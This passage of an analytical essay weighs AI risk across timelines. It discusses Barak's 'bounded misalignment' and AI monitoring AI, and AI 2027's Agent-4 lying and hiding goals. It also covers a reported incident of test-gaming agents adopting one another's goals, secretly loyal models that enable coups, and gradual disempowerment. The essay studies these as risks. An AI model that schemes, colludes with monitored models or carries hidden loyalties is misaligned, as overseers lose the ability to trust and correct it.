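Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives what may be the best reply to this argument. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he says current models exhibit "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, its failure is still related to the task. It might follow the letter of its instructions and miss the point, or break rules any user would expect it to respect in order to succeed. It generally does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own.

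If models keep trying to do the jobs they are given, AI can monitor AI, because a model told to write code and a model told to look for sabotage won't conspire. If three monitors each miss one bad action in five and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. If the monitors share a secret goal with the model they are watching, adding more of them doesn't help. Copies of the same model probably fall somewhere in between, because even honest copies have the same blind spots.

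Monitors could also be as capable as the models they watch, or more capable if they had more time to think. Developers use weaker monitors because they trust them more, but Barak argues that bounded misalignment removes this reason. If Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4, OpenBrain could then simply have other copies of Agent-4 do the checking. This would save much of the time that Kokotajlo thinks safety requires.

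Barak's evidence is that models can already make long plans but don't seem to scheme. For example, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He acknowledges that he hasn't defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it is the main kind in current models, and he can't rule out that scheming will emerge as models improve. He also thinks bounded misalignment could itself be extremely harmful when AI is used for high-stakes work.

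The Hugging Face break-in fits Barak's description in one important respect, because the agents were mainly trying to pass their test. But they also adopted one another's goals, and his argument depends on monitors following their own instructions. The agents were working on similar tasks, so the incident is only weak evidence about how a monitor would behave.

One of the high-stakes uses that concern Barak is AI research done by AI, which he treats as a continuous process instead of a series of numbered models. He thinks it very unlikely that the level of misalignment would stay exactly constant during this process, so it should either grow or shrink as AI improves AI. In a fast takeoff, shrinking misalignment would make AI safer as it became more capable, while growing misalignment would leave people very little time to notice. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink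 through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, whereas Kokotajlo calls alignment a deep unsolved problem. The disagreement matters for timelines because money can speed up good execution much more reliably than it can produce a discovery.

### Do human values survive further training?

Forethought suggests that systems trained on human text might be unusually easy to align, which is another reason for hope. This applies especially to early arrival, because AI built by 2027 would almost certainly use the current paradigm.

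The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In its account, pretraining produces a harmless model that understands human concepts fairly well, although it may understand concepts like "virtuous" less accurately than ones like "sandwich". Companies then successfully train the model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

The trouble starts when developers train a model to carry out long, difficult tasks. The model gradually stops counting convenient phrasing as lying, and it learns that lying is acceptable when a task requires it. Goals that were once only useful, such as acquiring resources or impressing people, become ends in themselves. This is best-guess speculation, and Forethought's point is just as tentative. A model can understand human values without acting on them, so the danger depends on how much further training an assistant's good character can survive.

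### What evidence would decide between them

The two sides largely agree about today's models. Agent-3, which is misaligned but has no plan against its makers, is close to what Barak describes. They disagree about whether more training would turn such a model into something like Agent-4.

The most useful evidence would therefore be how failures change as companies add reinforcement learning. Barak would be wrong about the new models if their failures began to serve the same hidden purpose across unrelated tasks. For example, a model might do good work on everything except research that could expose it, or monitors with different instructions might hide the failures of the models they watch.

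It is hard to show that a model isn't scheming, because an aligned model and a very good schemer would produce the same test results. Barak recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming when it first emerges. This works if the tendency to scheme appears gradually, and before the skill to hide it.

Researchers can also test their detection methods directly by having one team train a hidden goal into a model and a second team try to find it without knowing what it is. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's methods can't reliably detect or remove a hidden goal in experiments with deliberately misaligned models. If real teams consistently succeeded, including with large models trained to resist discovery, the argument from hidden failures would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if models kept reasoning in readable text and that text accurately predicted what they did.

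Detecting warning signs might not prevent a takeover. Barak expects us to see some if we are on the path *AI 2027* describes. In that scenario, OpenBrain sees them, but its committee votes to continue.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's authors, found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. A July update raised the figure to about 75%.

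The results varied between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. For METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete 80% of the time, the result depends on the prediction used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's underlying model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

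At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its November report, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. But the comparison covers only one measure at one company, and it relies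 on METR's heavily redacted report.

Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier.

Both findings could be correct, because AI can make researchers much faster and still be unable to finish long projects without them. The Indian Express reports that humans still run the research at Anthropic and use AI largely as an assistant. METR, however, sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Employees using the strongest internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since overall progress has only about doubled, either they are overestimating the benefit or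 most of their extra output does little to speed up progress.

All of these comparisons are about speed. They provide little evidence about whether a model would hide its goals or whether a company would continue after finding out, and the case for takeover depends on both. The AI Futures Project considered its forecasts much less well grounded after 2026, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears about a dangerous model inside OpenBrain from a leak in October 2027, when it is already better at AI research than any human. In reality, people learned of the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, while humans were still running the research.

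## When is a seizure of power by a few people most likely?

*AI 2027* also has an ending in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that follows human orders. No AI takes over, but only ten to twenty people decide its orders, and they could use it to rule everyone else.

The likelihood of a seizure of power by a few people depends on how far ahead the leading project is, which country it is in, and how much of the state's work AI already does. All three tend to vary with AI timelines, but they don't all push the risk in the same direction.

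### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse orders, stall or talk to a journalist. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could escape this limit by replacing these people with AI that obeys him alone. They mean AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which is far more advanced than today's systems.

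There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. Someone who commands robots doesn't have to win soldiers over. It might not take many robots either, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

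Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and they also expect AI to help with more traditional methods.

| Route | How it works | Does it need AI already in the armed forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys the head of state even when his orders are illegal | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI appears to serve the state but really serves someone else, such as the head of an AI company | Yes |
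| Hacking | Someone with much better hacking AI than everyone else disables or seizes military systems | Yes |
| Secret build-up | AI designs weapons and robots make them, so no human worker can raise the alarm | No |
| Traditional coup or erosion of democracy | AI plans strategy, writes propaganda and finds legal loopholes, or replaces officials who might refuse | No |

Military AI could inherit a secret loyalty from models built long before an army buys it. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI that follows his instructions, then tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, until secretly loyal models were designing and running weapons. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but this deception is basic and easy to discover. Making a model secretly loyal today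 would also take a lot of technical work by people who might object, whereas once AI does the research, nobody else at the company would need to know.

Armed forces are unlikely to rely on autonomous weapons by 2027, so if AI arrives early, a coup would probably have to be carried out without them. It would most likely begin with a few company executives or senior officials who have far better AI than everyone else. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. In a fast takeoff, getting access a few months earlier could mean having vastly more capable AI.

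A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. If the plotters wrongly believe their AI is aligned, it might help them seize power and then remove them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. When alignment is poor, people's attempts to seize power therefore also make a misaligned AI takeover more likely.

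### A committee with an obedient superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's slowdown ending describes what might happen if alignment works. After the vote, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It also does research much more slowly, so OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks.

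To protect that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and makes them sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, now controls the most powerful AI in the country.

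DeepCent catches up by December, and then OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again because it has more computing power. The merger lets OpenBrain do the safety work, but it also removes the rivals that could have kept OpenBrain in check. Davidson and colleagues warn against such a merger unless it is needed to reduce other risks. With only one leading project, outsiders may not understand its AI well enough to find a secret loyalty, and the government and armed forces have no other supplier. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could also invest more in safety and protect its models better from theft.

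Some people on the committee fantasise about taking over the world, but several things stop them, at least for a while. Secret loyalties in the AI are hard to hide when people can read its reasoning. The whole committee must approve changes to the AI's rules, and members can read the logs of one another's conversations with it. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly on principle and partly for fear of being exposed if it didn't.

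The AI Futures Project doesn't think this arrangement could last. The committee would either hand its power to Congress and the public or use AI to end democracy, and the AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible. If the committee ended democracy, it could probably rule indefinitely. The outcome would matter well beyond the US, because by then American AI would have helped overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries would have joined a world government under obvious US control.

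The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) calls the committee's degree of control a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. Team members put the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI doesn't take over first.

With ten more years, Congress could hire people who understand superintelligence and settle in advance who may give it orders. In the story, Congress first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper, a few weeks before the merger. But the merger happens because of competition with China, which might be fiercer in 2037 than in 2027.

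### From an American danger to a Chinese one

Forethought's comparison of timelines estimates this risk, counting power as extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people control approximately all of the world's resources at some point in the next century or so. A committee like the one in *AI 2027* would usually be small enough to qualify.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, made separate guesses. Mia started with the chance that the US or China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. She then guessed how likely extreme concentration of power would be in each case. Multiplying her inputs gives the following results.

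| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US becomes dominant | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup, if the US is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| **Risk through the US** | **18.7%** | **5.5%** | **2.5%** |
| China becomes dominant | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration, if China is dominant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Risk through China** | **5%** | **15%** | **25%** |
| **Total** | **23.7%** | **20.5%** | **27.5%** |

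The total changes little, but its main source reverses. The US accounts for almost four-fifths of the risk in 2027 and less than a tenth in 2045. (Mia's own totals are 24%, 20% and 25%. The inputs she lists for 2045 give a slightly higher figure than the one she reports, but they are only rough.)

Will's estimate of the total risk also falls and then rises, from about 20% in 2027 to 13.5% in 2035 and 20% in 2045. His inputs imply that China accounts for roughly 2, 7.5 and 15 percentage points of those totals. Both authors find the lowest risk in the medium case, when takeoff is already slower but Chinese dominance is still fairly unlikely.

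These figures all assume that AI itself does not take over, so the overall chance of extreme concentration is lower. The reduction is largest where takeover is most likely. For example, if the chance of takeover in 2027 were 30%, Mia's 24% would fall to about 17%.

### How much depends on the 50%

Forethought doesn't explain why the risk under Chinese dominance should be 50% rather than, say, 25%. There are good reasons to think the risk is higher than in the US. China's leaders wouldn't have to cancel competitive elections or defeat independent courts, and AI could end their dependence on officials and soldiers.

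But controlling China is very different from fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything in the world. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, and its leaders might leave many of them with wealth and authority. The government could also change before 2045. Barak argues that a world dominated by China under its present regime would not be free, but a world ruled by a large party could be deeply unfree without meeting Forethought's definition.

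The next table shows Mia's total with lower values for the Chinese figure and everything else unchanged.

| Extreme concentration, if China is dominant | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

If the figure is below about 41%, the risk is lower in 2045 than in 2027. At 10%, the risk falls by more than half. So Mia's finding that the total risk hardly changes depends heavily on this figure, which she doesn't defend in detail. The reversal depends on it much less, since China remains the larger source of risk in 2045 unless the figure is below 5%.

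### Would a later date favour China?

The reversal also depends on China having a better chance of dominance if AI arrives later. Forethought expects that Chinese companies would then have more time to catch up and to learn to make advanced chips at home. It also thinks that a later intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on chip production, and that China may be better than the US at expanding industry quickly. Barak points out that China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the US and the gap is growing. He thinks export controls can give the US some time, but that it also has to build more power stations and data centres.

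It seems reasonable to expect the American lead to be less secure in 2045 than in 2027. But a 50% chance of Chinese dominance is a much stronger claim. A lot could change in two decades, and the US could respond to the same trends by building more.

A slower takeoff should also make it harder for any country to dominate, because rivals have more time to respond. Will therefore lowers the chance that anyone becomes dominant from 90% in 2027 to 60% in 2045, while Mia lowers it only from 95% to 85%. If we use Will's figures for 2045, which give each country a 30% chance, and keep Mia's other inputs, the total for that year falls from 27.5% to about 17%.

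Mia may also be too optimistic about the US. She lowers the American coup risk from 22% to 7% because takeoff is probably slower and the world better prepared. But by 2045 the armed forces may have used autonomous weapons for years, making possible the kinds of coup that are mostly impossible in 2027. Forethought expects government control of AI projects to become more likely with time, and Davidson and colleagues think a single government project could greatly increase the danger. If the coup risk stayed at 22%, the American contribution in 2045 would be 7.7 percentage points instead of 2.5. That is still much less than the Chinese contribution, unless the 50% figure is far too high.

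A coup in the US is mainly a danger on short timelines, and it is most likely if one American project gets far ahead. On long timelines, extreme concentration of power is more likely to come through China. We can't tell from the estimates with any confidence whether the total risk is higher or lower on longer timelines. The estimates also leave out cases where a dictator takes over the US but never dominates the world.

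### Democratic erosion by automated government

A government can also use AI to weaken democracy over many years without superintelligence. Systems that can read files, watch camera footage and process cases would be enough. This differs from gradual disempowerment because somebody is deliberately gathering power.

Barak recalls in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, its secret police. In a country of 340 million people, that would be 3.4 million informants. He worries about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", in which AI tax inspectors would pursue the government's opponents without leaking, resigning or reporting their orders.

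The law might not have to change for this to happen. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a government with a few thousand intelligence analysts could soon have millions or tens of millions of AI analysts, making it effectively free to track an ordinary person. That is an exaggeration at current prices, since ten million agents working around the clock would cost about $350 billion a year at the $4 an hour that Anthropic's research agents cost. But watching a few thousand journalists and opposition politicians would already be cheap for a government.

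*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) argues that citywide face recognition, automatic removal of social media posts and crime-prediction software already strengthen authoritarian governments. *AI in Government* (2025), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, argues that Elon Musk's plans for automating the US civil service had much more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public. The essay adds that a different administration could use the same technology well.

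Davidson and colleagues describe another slow effect, similar to the "resource curse" in some oil-rich countries. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on taxpayers and often becomes less accountable to them. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, rulers would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered and would feel much less pressure from strikes.

Governments are likely to automate more of their work on long timelines, because AI has more years to spread through ministries and police forces before anyone automates AI research. The 7% coup risk for 2045 assumes that American institutions have used those years to prepare. If successive governments have instead replaced independent officials with obedient AI, the institutions could be weaker than they are today.

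### Stronger AI for the overseers

Barak wants the people who watch the government, including the press and ordinary citizens, to have strong AI too. He says Congress and the courts are adopting AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to check a government that acts at AI speed. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, similarly thinks new laws won't be enough unless legislatures and courts use AI to enforce them.

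AI has some advantages as an inspector. An official can't hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. It could also examine more classified material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

Barak has much less faith that good values will lead AI to refuse to help with a power grab. A model working inside a classified system can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not realise what its work is for. He also doesn't want AI to decide when to leak state secrets. Davidson and colleagues would rely on the models more, and want AI to refuse to help with coups and to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because some steps toward a coup look much like legal lobbying or routine security work.

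They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, and Barak's proposal needs a similar precaution. If one company supplied both the AI a ministry uses and the AI that inspects it, a secret loyalty could compromise both. Even an honest AI inspector can only report what it finds, so someone still has to enforce the court's ruling, and the police may be automated by then.

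## Why is gradual loss of human influence the central danger when AI spreads for decades?

A government might automate its police just to save money, but citizens would still lose the protection of officers who can refuse orders. If companies, ministries, newspapers and armies all made similar choices over several decades, people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it.

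Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for this danger in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say people keep institutions working in their interest partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and complaining. People also have influence without trying. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can treat people too badly for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than voting. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

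AI could end that dependence. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, with no secret goals and no cooperation against humans. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose business to firms that don't, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival governments. People might eventually be unable to command meaningful resources or influence what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment. They think it could be permanent and could even lead to extinction.

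### What institutions need people for

In the US, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Shops sell coffee because customers want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be people's main source of money, and production would depend less on what people want.

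Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. AI may do the complicated ones better than people too. A company can also copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Expecting automation can also make it happen sooner. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need AI to fill the gap.

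Wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over a growing fraction of tasks. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in 2035 would not rule out very low pay in 2045.

People could lose economic influence but still live well on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

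States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this dependence. They say that even some authoritarian governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

An automated state might have less crime, less corruption and better services. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI what the law says, which laws to pass and how to write them. Protest would achieve less against a government that could predict it and didn't need the protesters' cooperation.

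Culture is the hardest case to assess. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that spread or die out. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers usually disappeared with their community. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what was published, harmful ideas could survive without healthy human communities.

Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, has been cited as an early example of culture becoming less dependent on people. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, so it shows only that AI can preserve a cultural pattern, not that culture could stop depending on people.

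### A state that no longer depends on wages

The mechanism is easiest to follow in public finance. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison with oil-rich states as Davidson and colleagues. The following invented example illustrates the mechanism with numbers, assuming a 30% tax on all income.

| Invented example | Before AI | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
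| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Other income, later mostly from AI | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on other income | 12 | 81 |
| Total tax | 30 | 90 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

The state is three times as rich as before, and workers earn half as much. The government could easily make up the difference by paying households 30, a third of its revenue.

But the government now gains much less from people's work. At the start, schooling that raised wages by 10% would have brought in 1.8 in extra tax, or 6% of all revenue. Thirty years later, the same raise would bring in 0.9, or 1%. A long general strike would once have stopped most production. If AI can keep everything else running, a strike now costs the state at most a tenth of its revenue. Households have therefore lost most of their economic leverage over the state. They also get half their income from the government,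 if it makes the payments, which gives the state more leverage over them.

Suppose voters then ask for larger payments, funded by a higher tax on AI companies. These companies already provide most of the government's revenue, so the government would fear a threat to move abroad. They can also spend part of their profits on lobbying, and they may run the systems that inform voters about the dispute and advise ministers on the tax. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking, and it had to rely on human lawyers and advertisers.

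Regulating what AI tells the public would give the government more control over what voters hear, even though voters are supposed to control the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect many fixes to have this problem. When people use one institution to correct another, they come to depend more on the first, which is under the same pressure to replace them with AI.

Nothing in the example forces the government to stop paying. People can still vote, and the main uncertainty in the argument is whether votes are enough without economic leverage.

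### Other slow routes to catastrophe

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) had described a related outcome, which he called "going out with a whimper". Training makes AI very good at achieving goals that people can measure, and these often differ from what people want. For example, a city that wants less crime might train an AI system to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure, and the system could do this by discouraging people from reporting. At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to find the problems too, and that AI would also have to be trained on something measurable.

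In this story the AI systems have slightly wrong goals, so better alignment would help a lot. Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble even if every system does what its user wants, because the users compete with one another. The problem they describe is therefore harder to solve with technical research. Christiano's post also describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually seize control, but that is a misaligned takeover after a long buildup.

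In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a misaligned superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and messages have made it hard to trust anything, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

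People in this version of 2040 would know that things were going badly, but under gradual disempowerment the economy might boom throughout and there might never be a collapse. The two dangers therefore call for different measurements. To detect the one Kasirzadeh describes, governments would have to track how well power grids, markets and public trust recover from shocks. To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

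The least convincing part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

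In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak also guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, no single event or cause will be to blame. He compares such an outcome to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

He sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies and security agencies have the best ones. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

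This story is hard to assign to one mechanism because it includes unemployment, unequal access to AI, misaligned models that act without permission, and an arms race, and it ends in a sudden attack. Barak also expects the changes to happen within a short period, and says the 2030 in his title could just as well be 2035 or 2040. A catastrophe with many causes therefore doesn't need a long timeline. If his guess is right, it may be less useful to ask which mechanism is dominant than which ones make the others worse.

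### Slow progress that leaves people in charge

Other authors expect slow progress to be fairly safe. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes scenarios that differ in whether AI capabilities grow quickly or level off, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In the "Plateau" scenario, companies run out of high-quality training data, and AI agents keep losing track of long tasks. Investors lose interest in ever-larger data centres, and smaller models that run on phones and laptops become popular. In early 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

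In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest improvements. AI shares crash and many start-ups fail, but useful products survive. Doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses, most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival matches the result and publishes its model for anyone to download. A research group removes the model's safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use the altered version to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The US, the EU and China ban the publication of very large models, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. By 2029 companies and citizens have better defences but much less trust.

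People stay in charge in both endings, but both stories stop in 2029, so they can't show what decades of diffusion would do. "Decentralised mayhem" also depends on a breakthrough, so it is only partly a story about slow progress. CFG's "Big AI" scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment. In it, a few companies provide the AI that people use for most of daily life, and some people feel they have lost control over their lives.

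CFG's "Plateau" scenario has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, whereas METR found in October that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Progress could still stall, but AI would by then be much more capable than the scenario assumes, so it would replace more human work as it spread over the following decades.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for optimism about the longer term. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. They think humans can stay in control during this process, and that people's work will increasingly consist of directing and supervising AI.

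Slow diffusion would help at first. A hospital that adopts AI over twenty years can reject bad systems, and lawmakers can learn from other countries' mistakes. But a company has a financial reason to keep humans supervising AI only while the supervision saves more than it costs. Suppose a mistake costs the company $1,000 and having a person check each case costs $5. If the AI makes a mistake in one case out of a hundred, a check that catches every mistake saves $10 on average, so the company pays for it. If the AI improves to one mistake in a thousand, the check saves only $1 and the company drops it.

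The company's decision is sensible, and its customers may be better off. But the people who did the checking could also have noticed the system harming outsiders, and the company had no reason to count that benefit. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws could require human supervision anyway, though they expect companies to look for ways around such laws. The pressure to do so would grow with the cost of compliance.

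### Would voters stop it?

Barak doesn't believe that AI could create a permanent underclass in a country that stays democratic. If AI hurt most voters economically, he argues, the government would have to respond. Economic growth from AI could pay for a much larger safety net and still reduce the deficit.

American voters showed in November's ballot measures on data centres that they will act against AI. Democracies also look after many people who do little paid work, such as pensioners, whose benefits politicians are usually afraid to cut. Income from natural resources does not always weaken democracy either, as Norway has remained democratic with a large income from oil.

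These examples are encouraging but limited. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and most Norwegians of working age still work and pay taxes. No country has tried to remain democratic when its government could do without nearly everyone's labour. Barak assumes that democracy survives, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, except in name.

Voters also respond better to pain than to a painless loss of influence. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the sluggish response to climate change, and says AI risk may resemble climate change in being "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". So voters would probably force a government to deal with mass poverty, but it is much less clear that comfortable voters would insist on keeping humans in jobs that AI does better, just to preserve their bargaining power.

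### Would people accept the trade?

People might understand all this and still choose to hand over control. Most individuals already have almost no influence over their government, and many live well because the law protects them. If AI offered longer lives, less work and better public services, they might not miss the little influence they had.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment could be comfortable. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. They would still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources to its own ends.

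People could become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose people control 90% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 3% a year, while AI systems control 10% and theirs grows by 10% a year. After about 33 years, AI systems control half of all wealth, though people are 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start. After 50 years, people are 4.4 times as rich as at the start but control only a quarter of all wealth.

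Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that when growth is rapid, people can't avoid this just by owning the AI and collecting the higher return themselves. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders might similarly receive dividends from companies they no longer understood or controlled. But many landowners stayed comfortable after they lost power, so the example also gives some support to people who would accept losing influence if they could live comfortably.

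The comfort would last only as long as the institutions kept protecting people. At present the police, judges and soldiers who enforce the law are human and need its protection themselves. Once AI did this work, people would depend on AI to keep respecting their rights, even when the resources that supported them could be used more profitably. Whether the trade is good therefore depends less on how rich people become than on whether they could enforce its terms later. Those who accepted it would also be making the decision for their grandchildren.

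### Could people take the work back?

Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse AI adoption if it went badly. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees and had no other way to get it done. AIs that didn't want a reversal would be doing almost everything in the world, and they would be powerful enough to prevent one.

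In a discussion with Christiano in the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman doubts that a society would stay halfway to this point for long and expects one of the extremes instead. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the ability to do that, they would go on to lose almost all control.

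Shulman's argument works well against Christiano's story, in which AI has the wrong goals and better AI can correct them, but less well against competition. A country with perfectly obedient AI might still be afraid to give jobs back to people, because a rival that kept using AI would become stronger. But trustworthy AI could help rivals negotiate a limit and check that both sides kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They say aligning individual systems is not sufficient, but they don't show that people with excellent AI advisers would fail to solve the remaining problem.

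Replacing people with AI also becomes harder to reverse as their skills disappear. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI can hire them back a year later. After thirty years, most of them will have retired, few people will have trained to replace them, and hardly anyone will be left to teach radiology. The same could happen to tax inspectors, engineers and army officers. A country could prevent this by continuing to train people, but it would have to pay for skills it didn't expect to use.

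### What actually takes decades

This loss of skills is the part of the argument that most clearly requires decades, because a workforce takes about forty years to turn over. Customs and expectations may also take a generation to change. People who remember human judges might object to automated courts that their grandchildren take for granted.

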